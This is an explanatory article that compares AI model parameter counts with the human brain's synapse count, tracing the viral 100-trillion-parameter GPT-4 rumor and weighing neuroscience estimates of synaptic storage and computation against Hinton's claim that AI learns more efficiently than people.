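# Comparing the parameter counts of AI models with the brain's 100 trillion synapses

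## Counting both sides, and the rumor of a 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4

The human brain contains roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where nerve cells signal to one another. The largest artificial intelligence (AI) models contain trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Journalists, executives and researchers often compare the two figures to convey how big a model is. Some also draw conclusions from the comparison about how well the model learns, or about when AI will match people.

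A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, and the strength of the signal's effect can change with experience. Neuroscientists think much of learning consists of such changes.

An artificial neural network is loosely based on this layout. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. Those weights make up most of the parameters. To train a language model, developers run huge amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that it gets slightly better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word).

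Synapses and parameters are both adjustable strengths of connections, which is why people compare their counts, though a synapse also does several things that a parameter does not. Press reports often call both "connections."

### The synapse count

The quickest way to estimate the number of synapses in the brain is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each. The usual figure is 86 billion neurons, and estimates of the synapses on each run from about 1,000 to 10,000, which gives a total between 86 trillion and 860 trillion. Two popular sources start from the same 86 billion neurons but give different totals. Scientific American's *The brain, solved* gives "some 100 trillion synapses", while Aberlin, in *Special Delivery*, a column in the magazine The Scientist, gives a quadrillion, ten times as many.

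Even the figure of 86 billion neurons is disputed. It comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked back from the published averages and found that the four brains had between 79 and 95 billion neurons each. With such a small sample, the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. He found only one other study that used the same method, on five elderly women, and it points to an average between 61 and 73 billion. Differences in age, brain weight or laboratory procedure might explain the gap, but nobody has shown which. The neuroscientist Roberto Lent, who worked on the 2009 study and whose group also ran the study of women, replied to the criticism in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He defended the figure, stressed how hard post-mortem research on human brains is, and recommended caution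 in using such estimates.

This disagreement changes the estimated synapse total by perhaps a quarter, which is small next to the tenfold uncertainty in the number of synapses per neuron.

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, makes it harder to estimate the number of synapses from the number of neurons. It accounts for a tenth of the brain's mass but, according to the reference database BioNumbers, holds 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the total. Most of them are granule cells, which are tiny and receive only a handful of inputs each. Neurons in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, have about 7,000 synapses apiece. Applying that number to all 86 billion neurons gives 600 trillion synapses, including 480 trillion in the cerebellum, which is almost certainly far too many. If cerebellar neurons averaged 100 synapses each, they would add only 7 trillion. Multiplying all the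 brain's neurons by a single average therefore gives an unreliable estimate.

A better method counts synapses in small samples of tissue and scales up by volume, without counting neurons. Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003) used it in *Stereology of Neuronal Connections* to study the neocortices of five men who had died at an average age of 22. They took random blocks from every region, stained the synapses and cut the blocks into slices less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick. Then they compared neighbouring slices under an electron microscope and counted the synapses that appeared in one slice but not in the next, which gave large and small synapses the same chance of being counted.

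The researchers counted 1,440 synapses and used that count, corrected for tissue that had shrunk by 22% in the laboratory, to estimate a density of about 280 million synapses per cubic millimetre. The average neocortex measured 590 cubic centimetres, which makes 165 trillion synapses. Estimates for the five men ranged from 130 to 193 trillion.

Other papers give nearly the same number. *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig, Marner and colleagues, 2003) gives about 150 trillion synapses for the neocortex, and *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) gives 164 trillion. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Pakkenberg also co-wrote the Tang paper, and the 2001 figure comes from five young men's brains, very probably the same five used in the Tang paper.

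*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) made a more independent check possible. The team mapped a piece of cortex that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. They cut it into 5,019 slices, imaged each one and used software to trace the cells and find the synapses. The software detected 149.9 million synapses in 1.05 cubic millimetres, or about 153 million after the team corrected for the software's errors. Scaled up to a neocortex of 590 cubic centimetres, the corrected count comes to roughly 86 trillion synapses, about half of what Tang and colleagues found.

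Some of the gap exists because the sample includes a strip of white matter, the wiring beneath the cortex, where synapses are sparse. The sample also comes from one patient with a long illness, and its neurons were about a third less dense than earlier work had suggested for that part of the brain. Regional differences do not explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues measured 270 million synapses per cubic millimetre in the same lobe.

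The human brain has no single synapse count, even in principle, because the number also changes with age. According to *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex*, the density of synapses in that region peaks between the ages of one and two, at about 50% above the adult average.

The neocortex alone probably has between 85 and 165 trillion synapses in a typical adult, and none of these studies counted the other synapses in the rest of the brain. For the whole brain, 100 trillion is a good order-of-magnitude estimate, though more likely too low than too high. It is too imprecise to support an argument that depends on a factor of two or three.

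### The parameter count

A model's parameter count can be calculated from the dimensions its developers choose for the network. Many large models now have two totals, so the choice of which to use needs care.

Such models use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer has many smaller blocks of weights, the "experts", instead of one large block, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The total parameters are all those the model stores, and the active parameters are those it uses for any one token.

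Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how much total and active parameter counts can differ. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, in 93 layers, all but one of which use experts. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, gives the dimensions of the experts, so readers can check the total. Each of the 896 experts the router chooses from consists of three grids of weights, each 3,584 by 3,072. That makes 33 million parameters per expert, 29.6 billion per layer, and 2.72 trillion over 92 layers, which is nearly the whole model.

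For each token, though, the router picks only 16 of the 896 experts. Those 16 contribute about 49 billion parameters across all the layers. The other 55 billion active parameters are in parts of the model that every token passes through, such as two additional experts in each layer.

Against 100 trillion synapses, Kimi K3 is one thirty-sixth of a brain by its total parameter count, or about one 960th by its active count. The total is the fairer choice, since the 100 trillion also includes every synapse, busy or idle. The active count still matters because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the amount of computation depends on the active parameters, while the amount of knowledge a model can store depends on the total, all of which must be held in memory. A writer who wants the model to look small or large can change the ratio by a factor of 27 by choosing which count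 to use.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders cannot do this count for many of the best-known ones. Any figure for them is a leak, an estimate or a guess. The lack of official figures gave rise to the field's most famous wrong count, the rumor of a 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4.

### How GPT-4 came to have 100 trillion parameters

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3, which it released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. In August 2021 the chip maker Cerebras announced that a cluster of its machines could run a network of 120 trillion parameters, about a hundred times larger than the biggest then in existence. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, called such networks "brain-scale" in an interview with VentureBeat, noting that the brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses. The largest existing hardware clusters handled about 1 trillion parameters,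 which the article equated with 1 trillion synapses, or 1% of a brain. The article gave no reason for treating one parameter as equivalent to one synapse.

The 120 trillion figure was the number of parameters the hardware could hold. Feldman told Wired magazine that Cerebras had tested the system with synthetic parameters but had not trained a model, because no model of that size existed (Will Knight, 2021, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*). In the same interview, he made a remark that became much better known than the chip: "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He said it would not be ready for several years.

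Feldman was speaking secondhand about an unbuilt model, and his company was selling machines of that capacity. The next month the writer Alberto Romero turned his statement into a headline, "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters—500x the Size of GPT-3". Romero later critically examined the episode in *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge. His original headline had omitted Feldman's "about", and the text had changed "several years" to "a few years". About 100,000 people viewed that original article, many of them through Google, when Wired was the only other source.

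Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the rumor almost at once, at an online meetup that September of about 250 people, mostly from the internet forum LessWrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future* reports him saying that a 100-trillion-parameter model was a long way off and that OpenAI was not aiming for that size with GPT-4. He expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than GPT-3 and to gain more from better data and algorithms than from size. The evidence for these remarks is thin because nobody recorded the event, and the one written summary was taken down at the request of Altman, who wanted the conversation off the record.

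Romero waited until April 2022 to publish a second article with Altman's denial and add a warning to the first. In November he published a third. By his count the second article drew about 200,000 views, twice as many as the original, but the rumor kept spreading. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, people new to the subject began sharing charts that showed GPT-3 as a small dot and GPT-4 as an enormous circle. Few of the people who posted these charts gave a source, and two of the images drew a combined 5 million views on Twitter.

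Altman publicly responded to the rumor in January 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reports that he called the numbers "complete bullshit" and said people were "begging to be disappointed". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the chart.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size. Press reports that spring put it at about 1 trillion parameters. The estimate that has lasted is 1.8 trillion, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) was still repeating in 2026, in *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*. If that estimate is right, the rumored figure was about 55 times too high, and Altman's forecast at the meetup was also wrong, since 1.8 trillion is about ten times the size of GPT-3.

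Even with a correct number, the charts would have wrongly implied that a model with hundreds of times more parameters must be hundreds of times more impressive. A counterexample existed before most of the charts did: in November 2021, the Chinese company Alibaba had a model called M6 with 10 trillion parameters. *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), explains that this was possible because M6 was extremely sparse, meaning that it used a tiny share of its parameters at a time, and because it kept some of them outside the graphics chips (GPUs) that did the training. Alibaba trained it on 512 GPUs in ten days. The article rates M6's abilities below those of today's small open models.

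That last comparison is a little unfair to a model from 2021, and comparing training effort is more informative. According to the same article, GPT-4 was trained on 25,000 GPUs for nearly 100 days, which is about 500 times as many GPU-days as M6 received. On these figures, M6 had more than five times as many parameters as GPT-4, but GPT-4 changed the field. Developers have since stopped increasing parameter counts for their own sake.

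### Model sizes in late 2026

Models have still grown. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled the industry in early 2025, had 671 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has four times as many, and its developer, Moonshot AI, says it is the first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

For closed models there are only estimates. 钛媒体 gives 3 to 5 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and nearly 8 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, without explaining where these numbers come from. At one point the article lists Mythos 5 as an OpenAI product. Its figures are plausible given the size of Kimi K3, but they are weak evidence of how large the closed models are.

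A rumor much like the GPT-4 one spread in August 2026. On August 10 华尔街见闻 repeated a claim from an X account that the coming GPT-6, code-named Astra, had 10 trillion parameters. The next day 钛媒体 opened with the same rumor but stated later in the article that Astra had not reached 10 trillion. By August 31, 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese portal ifeng, had attached the figure to "Bel", supposedly the successor to the model behind GPT-6, in *ChatGPT新模型Bel被曝预训练完成，参数高达10万亿* (2026). Its sources were again leakers on social media. OpenAI has not published a parameter count for either model.

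The ifeng article likens 10 trillion parameters to the brain capacity of all the world's top experts combined and then multiplied. The usual comparison counts one parameter as one synapse, which makes 10 trillion parameters equivalent to a tenth of one brain's 100 trillion synapses.

LessWrong users have a joke unit for such comparisons, the "bee". One bee is a billion parameters, because a honeybee has about a billion synapses in the part of its brain that corresponds most closely to our cortex. They estimated this by the multiplication described above, using 140,000 bee neurons and the human figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron. GPT-3 comes to 175 bees and a human neocortex to about 140,000.

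For most purposes, it is enough to compare a model of 1 trillion parameters with a brain of 100 trillion synapses, the conventional figure. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, according to AgentWiki's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2*. The brain has about 100 synapses for each of the model's parameters, or about 3,000 for each active parameter. Both ratios assume that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter.

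## How many parameters a synapse is worth: the objections from neuroscience

A trillion-parameter model is a hundredth the size of a brain only if one synapse is worth one parameter. One way to test that is to compare how much information each can store, and another is to count the parameters needed to reproduce what a neuron does with its synapses. The storage comparison still puts the brain at close to 100 times the model's size, but the best-known experiment on computation seems to multiply that ratio by thousands.

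### How much a synapse can store

According to Neuroscience News, neuroscientists used to think that a synapse in the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories, could hold one or two bits. Two bits are enough to distinguish four strengths. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) raised the estimate to 4.7 bits.

They used electron microscope images of rat hippocampus. Many synapses there sit on spines, tiny knobs on the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Stronger synapses have bigger spine heads, so they could measure size instead of strength. It was harder to find out how precisely the brain sets that size.

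Sometimes one axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's outgoing signals, makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have the same history of signals, so if experience determines strength, they should end up the same size. Any difference in size shows how imprecisely experience sets their strength.

In 17 such pairs from three rats, the sizes typically varied by only about 8% around the pair's average, while the largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. With that much variation, two sizes must differ by about 17% for an observer to tell them apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. About 26 steps of 17% cover the sixtyfold range, and 26 sizes correspond to 4.7 bits, because 2 to the power of 4.7 is about 26. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

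In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reanalysed the main set of rat data without assuming a threshold. They sorted 288 spine heads into bins, with each bin's width set by the typical variation within a pair. This gave 24 sizes, which amount to 4.59 bits if all sizes are equally common and 4.1 bits after allowing for some being more common than others. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but they share data and several authors, and the newer estimate of precision rests on only 10 pairs.

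*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, a study of the mouse visual cortex, points to a lower number. It describes synapse size as the sum of a two-state part, small or large, and a graded part. When two synapses connected the same two cells, their two-state parts tended to match but their graded parts did not. The graded part may mostly reflect random fluctuation, in which case experience controls only about one bit of a synapse's strength. The rat result could still be right for the hippocampus. The rat pairs also sat within a few thousandths of a millimetre of each other, whereas synapses on distant branches of a cell may have different local histories.

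### How much a model stores per parameter

A parameter often takes up 16 bits of computer memory, but a model can store far less information in it than that. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people and calculated from the models' accuracy how many bits of fact each one had learned. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit. The models could use these facts to answer questions, not just recite the passages that contained them.

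The same experiments support comparing synapses with total parameters instead of active ones. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time but stored just 1.3 times less information than ordinary models of the same total size.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured raw memory capacity instead. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As they added more strings, memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits rather than 16 raised the figure only from 3.5 to 3.8.

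With these measurements, synapses and parameters can be compared in bits. At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses could store 470 trillion bits, or about 59 terabytes. At 3.6 bits each, 1 trillion parameters could store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. The brain's capacity would then be about 130 times larger, compared with 100 times when counting synapses and parameters alone. Using Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter raises the ratio to 235. If a synapse holds only one bit, as the mouse study suggests it might, and a parameter holds 3.6, the ratio falls to 28.

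Even the figure of 130 comes from comparing two different kinds of measurement. Researchers recovered the 3.6 bits of information from a working model, whereas the 4.7 bits come from counting the synapse sizes that an observer with a microscope could tell apart. Nobody knows how much of that information a brain can retrieve.

The closest equivalent to the number of sizes a synapse can have is the number of values a parameter can take. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding every parameter to one of 256 values lost no knowledge, but rounding to 16 values cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. A synapse with 26 sizes is much closer to the 16-value case. However, they rounded the parameters after training, and a brain that learns with coarse synapses from the start may store more in each one. Even so, 26 sizes can store at most 4.7 bits, and the brain probably can't use all of that.

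Capacity is also different from knowledge. Morris and colleagues found that once the training data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each example and began to learn general patterns. A model that has learned to add can answer sums it has never seen. Poor data can also waste capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored 20 times less useful knowledge when useless text outnumbered useful text seven to one and each useful fact appeared 100 times in training.

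Brains also forget. Barrett and van Rossum (2008) explain in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that when synapses have a limited number of strengths, new memories automatically overwrite old ones. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, a 2026 preprint, notes that neuroscience had no framework for measuring the information stored in a network's connections, and develops one for a simplified network. Nobody can yet say how much of the 470 trillion bits a real brain uses.

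### Copying one neuron with an artificial network

Measuring a synapse by how much it stores leaves out what the neuron does with its inputs. An artificial unit does little more than add its inputs up. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) tested how far a real neuron departs from simple addition by training artificial networks to imitate one.

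"Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks" starts with the simplest standard model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit could copy it. The paper then turns to a simulation of a large neuron from layer 5 of the rat cortex, including the shape of its dendrites and the electrical properties of its membrane. The researchers fed the simulated neuron random input patterns and trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. A good copy needed seven layers with 128 channels each.

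Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reports that the successful networks had five to eight layers, and that most had about 1,000 artificial neurons. Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough.

Most of the complexity came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. The current through it depends on the voltage in that part of the dendrite, so the effect of a signal at one synapse depends on what neighbouring synapses are doing. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer could copy the neuron.

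The full copy needed about 10 million parameters, according to *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same simulated cell. The cell had 1,278 inputs, so the copy used about 7,800 parameters per synapse. At that rate, the brain would match 780,000 models of 1 trillion parameters each, instead of the 100 it would match at one parameter per synapse.

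Readers quickly drew such conclusions. In *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, St Jules (2021) wrote that people who ignored the result would probably underestimate animal brains relative to artificial networks.

In July 2026 the same Hebrew University laboratory extended the method to human neurons. The method rates a neuron as more complex if its behaviour is harder to reproduce with an artificial network (Steigman 2026, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*). The team compared digital models of 12 human and 12 rat neurons and found the human ones more complex (Dolan 2026, *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*). It attributed the difference to the human neurons' larger, more branched dendrites and the stronger nonlinear response of their synapses.

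This is good evidence that a human neuron does something more complicated than a rat neuron. It does not give a number of parameters per human synapse, because the score depends on the artificial network doing the copying. Both studies also copied simulations, since nobody can record all of a living neuron's inputs and outputs. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that real neurons might be even more complex.

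### What a single weight leaves out

A parameter normally keeps the same value once training ends, but the strength of a synapse changes from moment to moment. A rapid burst of signals can temporarily strengthen or weaken it. Its effect also depends on where it sits on the dendrite and which of its neighbours are active. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, can alter the response of many synapses at once.

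Describing all this would take several numbers per synapse, but a synapse doesn't necessarily store several learned numbers. A synapse that weakens during a burst soon recovers, and many of the rules behind such changes are probably the same for all synapses of a given type. Language models also have short-term changes, since the text a model has just read affects how it handles the next word while its parameters stay the same.

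Rewiring is a stronger reason to value a synapse at more than one parameter. The brain can remove a synapse and grow another elsewhere, so the choice of which cells to connect can also store information. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* gives an upper limit on this information, equal to the number of bits needed to number the possible targets. With 1,000 possible targets, the limit is about 10 bits, about twice what the 26 strengths can store.

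This also shows that the usual count is inconsistent. Most language models have a fixed layout, so a weight close to zero still counts as a parameter although it does almost nothing, while a connection the brain has not made does not count as a synapse. The upper limit is generous, though, because it assumes an ideal observer who can see every connection, and a working network has to recover the information through its own signals.

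### Why a synapse may be worth less than a parameter

Synapses are unreliable and often release no chemical messenger when a signal arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many signals it would take to average out this randomness and reach the precision they had measured. A synapse that responds to one signal in ten would need about 1,300 signals, which would take 22 minutes at one per second. A synapse that responds half the time would need 145. The brain may therefore need many synapses, or a lot of time, to do what an artificial network does with one weight in one step.

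The same researchers suggest that this randomness could save energy, or that it could help learning the way "dropout" does in artificial networks. In dropout, developers randomly switch off parts of the network during training so that it does not fit its examples too closely.

Synapses can also duplicate one another. The estimate of 26 distinguishable sizes came from pairs of synapses that were nearly the same size, so the second in each pair stored almost nothing new. Such pairs were rare in the block of hippocampus, but two layer 5 neurons in the cortex can have four to eight synapses between them. If these tend to match, the brain has fewer independent strengths than synapses.

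Childhood development is another reason for caution. The density of synapses in the frontal cortex peaks in early childhood and falls by about a third by adulthood. Over the same period, the child learns to talk, read and reason. The number of synapses falls somewhat less than the density, because the growing brain spreads them through a larger volume. Selectively removing synapses may also be a form of learning. But having more synapses does not make a toddler more capable than an adult, and a count taken at the peak would be a poor measure of what the brain had learned.

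### Researchers who reject the comparison

Some critics think brains and artificial networks are too different for any conversion between synapses and parameters to make sense. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial networks back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science at the University of Manchester, calls their framework "complete rubbish" and says nervous systems are not wired that way.

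Cobb's criticism applies most directly to the 1943 model. The weights in modern networks are more like synapses because they are graded and change with training, but the networks' wiring is still unlike a brain's. Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, says in Discover Magazine's *AI and the Human Brain* that artificial units do "something like what actual neurons do", and that this is more than a metaphor.

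The neuroscientist Dean Burnett objects to a looser claim, that an AI could be "more powerful" than the brain. In June 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta was preparing a laboratory to pursue AI exceeding the powers of the human brain. Burnett (2025), in *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, called the idea "functionally meaningless". He pointed out that if power means electricity, the brain runs on about 20 watts and any working language model already uses more, and that if it means intelligence, nobody has a good way to measure it. He is right about the slogan. A comparison of synapses and parameters is more specific because it is clear what is being counted, but it becomes just as vague when a writer treats the result as a measure of intelligence.

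The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* says the brain has about 300 times as many connections as GPT-4, but that competence is unlikely to be purely a matter of size. It gives the example of bees, which manage complex tasks with tiny brains.

### Simulation cost and useful work

The figure of 7,800 parameters per synapse measures how hard it was for one kind of network to copy a neuron in detail, not how much useful work the neuron does. Simulating a pocket calculator's circuits in full physical detail would take a lot of computing power, even though the calculator only does arithmetic. Michael London, one of the researchers who copied the neuron, accepts part of this argument. Quanta Magazine reports that needing 1,000 artificial neurons to copy a biological neuron does not mean the biological neuron is exactly 1,000 times as complex.

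The computation and number of parameters needed to imitate a neuron also depend heavily on the method. The seven-layer network ran about 2,000 times faster than the equations it imitated, according to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power*. Spieler and colleagues then showed that the network could be much smaller by building an artificial neuron with internal memories that fade at different speeds, roughly as electrical and chemical changes do in a real cell. All the networks below predicted the firing of the same simulated neuron about equally well.

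| Network | Parameters | Parameters per synapse | 1-trillion-parameter models per brain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 10 million | 7,800 | 780,000 |
| LSTM, an older design for processing sequences | 266,000 | 210 | 21,000 |
| Neuron with fading memories | 53,000 | 41 | 4,100 |
| The same, with inputs grouped by branch | 8,104 | 6 | 630 |

The estimated number of parameters needed to model the same neuron fell by a factor of more than 1,000, so most of the original 10 million reflected a poor match between the network and the task. The last design used the researchers' knowledge of which synapses were neighbours, and it performed worse when they ignored the layout. But even 6 parameters per synapse may be too high for a comparison of learned quantities, because some of those parameters describe how this type of cell works, which the brain does not have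 to learn separately for every neuron.

The argument is weaker against the broader claim that complex neurons are useful. A single artificial neuron of the new type, with about 100,000 parameters, scored 77% on a test of whether a path connects two dots in an image, reading the image one pixel at a time. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, failed the test with about 600,000 parameters. But the single neuron had 150 internal memories, while about 20 were enough to copy the rat cell, and brains probably don't use its training method. Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing direct conclusions about what real neurons can learn.

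The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Quanta Magazine in 2021 that it is "an open question" whether complex neurons give a whole network an advantage. Researchers can now test this by changing the complexity of each neuron separately from the number of neurons. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) does so. Its main result is that the benefit of matching a neuron's connections to the structure of its sensory input depends on how complex the neuron is. A connection may therefore be worth more in one kind of neuron than in another, in which case no single number of parameters per synapse would be right for the whole brain.

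The reply therefore rules out counting each synapse as thousands of parameters, but not as a smaller number. At 6 parameters per synapse, a model with 1 trillion parameters would have about 1/600 as many as the brain. If each synapse stores only one bit and the rest of its complexity adds little, the fraction would be about 1/28.

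## Hinton's argument that AI learns better because it knows more with fewer connections

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, helped develop the method used to train today's neural networks. He argues that AI may learn better than people do, because a chatbot knows far more than a person yet has about a hundredth as many connections as a brain.

Hinton's argument holds only if synapses and parameters are roughly comparable, the chatbot really knows more than a person, and its learning algorithm is the reason. The first condition is met well enough, because even if each synapse stored only one bit, the brain would have 28 times the storage capacity of a trillion-parameter model. The other two are harder to judge.

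### Hinton's statements from 2023 to 2026

Hinton used to believe that AI would not reach human-level abilities until a network had as many parameters as the brain has synapses. At the time, the largest networks had about a billion parameters.

Hinton changed his mind in the spring of 2023 and left Google soon afterwards. Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, summarises an interview from that May in which Hinton estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had 500 billion to a trillion connections, against the brain's 100 trillion. He said that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, and suggested that it might have a "much better learning algorithm". According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said at a conference the same week that it knew a thousand times as much.

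The best-known version comes from an interview on the CBS programme 60 Minutes in October 2023. In the exchange, which Digital Scholarship reproduces, Scott Pelley asked Hinton whether AI systems were better at learning than the human mind, and Hinton said they might be. He explained that a chatbot knows far more with its trillion connections than a person does with 100 trillion, "which suggests it's got a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

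In *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton*, a February 2026 episode of Neil deGrasse Tyson's show StarTalk, Hinton said a big language model has "like 1% of your connections" (transcript, The Singju Post, 2026). But when a host asked whether AIs learn better than we do, he said they were solving a slightly different problem, rather than giving a plain yes as he had before.

### Whether a model knows more than a person

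Hinton's multiple has ranged from hundreds to thousands, and he has not backed any of these figures with a measurement. But a thousand is plausible for knowledge that comes in words. In the experiments with invented biographies, models stored up to about 2 bits of fact per parameter, which would be 2 trillion bits for a model with 1 trillion parameters. To know a thousandth as much, a person would have to retain 2 billion bits. People hear perhaps 100 million to 1 billion words by adulthood, so even at the top of that range they would have to retain 2 bits from every word.

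The weakness of Hinton's comparison is that it counts only knowledge people can write down. A brain also stores how to see, walk, use tools and recognise a friend's face, along with memories of the person's own life. Hinton includes the synapses that do all this in his 100 trillion, but leaves these skills and memories out when he compares how much the brain and the AI know.

One way to correct for this is to count only the parts of the brain that specialise in language. Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two regions most closely associated with producing and understanding speech, may contain 400 to 700 million neurons. At 1,000 synapses each, they would have 400 to 700 billion synapses, about as many as the largest language models of 2022 had parameters (Google's PaLM had 540 billion). At 7,000 each, the usual figure for the neocortex, they would have 3 to 5 trillion, or one to two times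 the size of Kimi K3. Both estimates remove most of the hundredfold gap in connections.

This correction probably goes too far, because a person's knowledge of birds or Paris is spread over much of the cortex, not just the language areas. But it does show how much the claim of "fewer connections" depends on comparing a language model with a whole brain.

The brain may also have more synapses than it needs. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) points out that brains can withstand severe damage early in development, even the removal of a hemisphere. The brain's low knowledge per synapse may therefore reflect spare capacity as much as poor learning.

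### Whether the algorithm is the reason

The algorithm Hinton has in mind is backpropagation. For each training example, the computer compares the network's output with the right answer. It then works backwards through the layers, calculating whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would have brought the output closer to that answer, and adjusts them all slightly. On StarTalk, Hinton contrasted this with changing one connection at a time and keeping the changes that help, which would take practically forever in a network with a billion connections.

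Nobody knows what rule determines which synapses the brain strengthens, so Hinton is comparing a known algorithm, backpropagation, with an unknown one. Some indirect evidence supports him. Gwern notes that researchers have been proposing learning rules the brain could plausibly follow since 1949, and that all of them have done worse than backpropagation or, at best, about as well. But these rules are guesses, and the brain's actual rule could be better than any of them.

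A more serious problem is that two networks can use the same algorithm and learn very different amounts per parameter. Alibaba's M6 and OpenAI's GPT-4 both learned by backpropagation, yet M6 was far less capable despite probably having more parameters. Hinton's reasoning implies that GPT-4 had a much better learning algorithm, but the obvious difference is that it got about 500 times as much training.

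The difference in experience between a chatbot and a person is larger still. In *Hostages* (2026), the mathematician Ernesto Mordecki roughly estimates that a large model trains on about 10 trillion words or tokens, while a person meets 100 million to 1 billion words by adulthood. The model therefore gets 10,000 to 100,000 times as much text. The table combines these figures with the usual connection counts and Hinton's claim that a model knows a thousand times as much as a person, whose knowledge is set at 1.

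| | Model | Person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Connections | 1 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Words or tokens | 10 trillion | 100 million to 1 billion |
| Words per connection | 10 | 1 per 100,000 to 1 per million |
| Knowledge | 1,000 | 1 |
| Knowledge per trillion connections | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Knowledge per billion words | 0.1 | 1 to 10 |

The model holds 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as the person, but the person has learned 10 to 100 times as much per word. The person is therefore the better learner in terms of sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets from a given amount of experience.

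This result is fairly robust. A person's advantage per word would disappear only if they read about 10 billion words, which would take 80 years at 250 words a minute without stopping to eat or sleep.

A person's learning is also limited by the number of words they encounter, while a model is limited by its storage capacity and has to compress its training text. Sixteen bits are enough to pick one word out of 65,000, so a billion words carry at most 16 billion bits, about a 30,000th of the 470 trillion bits that the brain's synapses might hold. At the same rate, 10 trillion tokens carry up to 160 trillion bits, more than 40 times what a trillion-parameter model can memorise.

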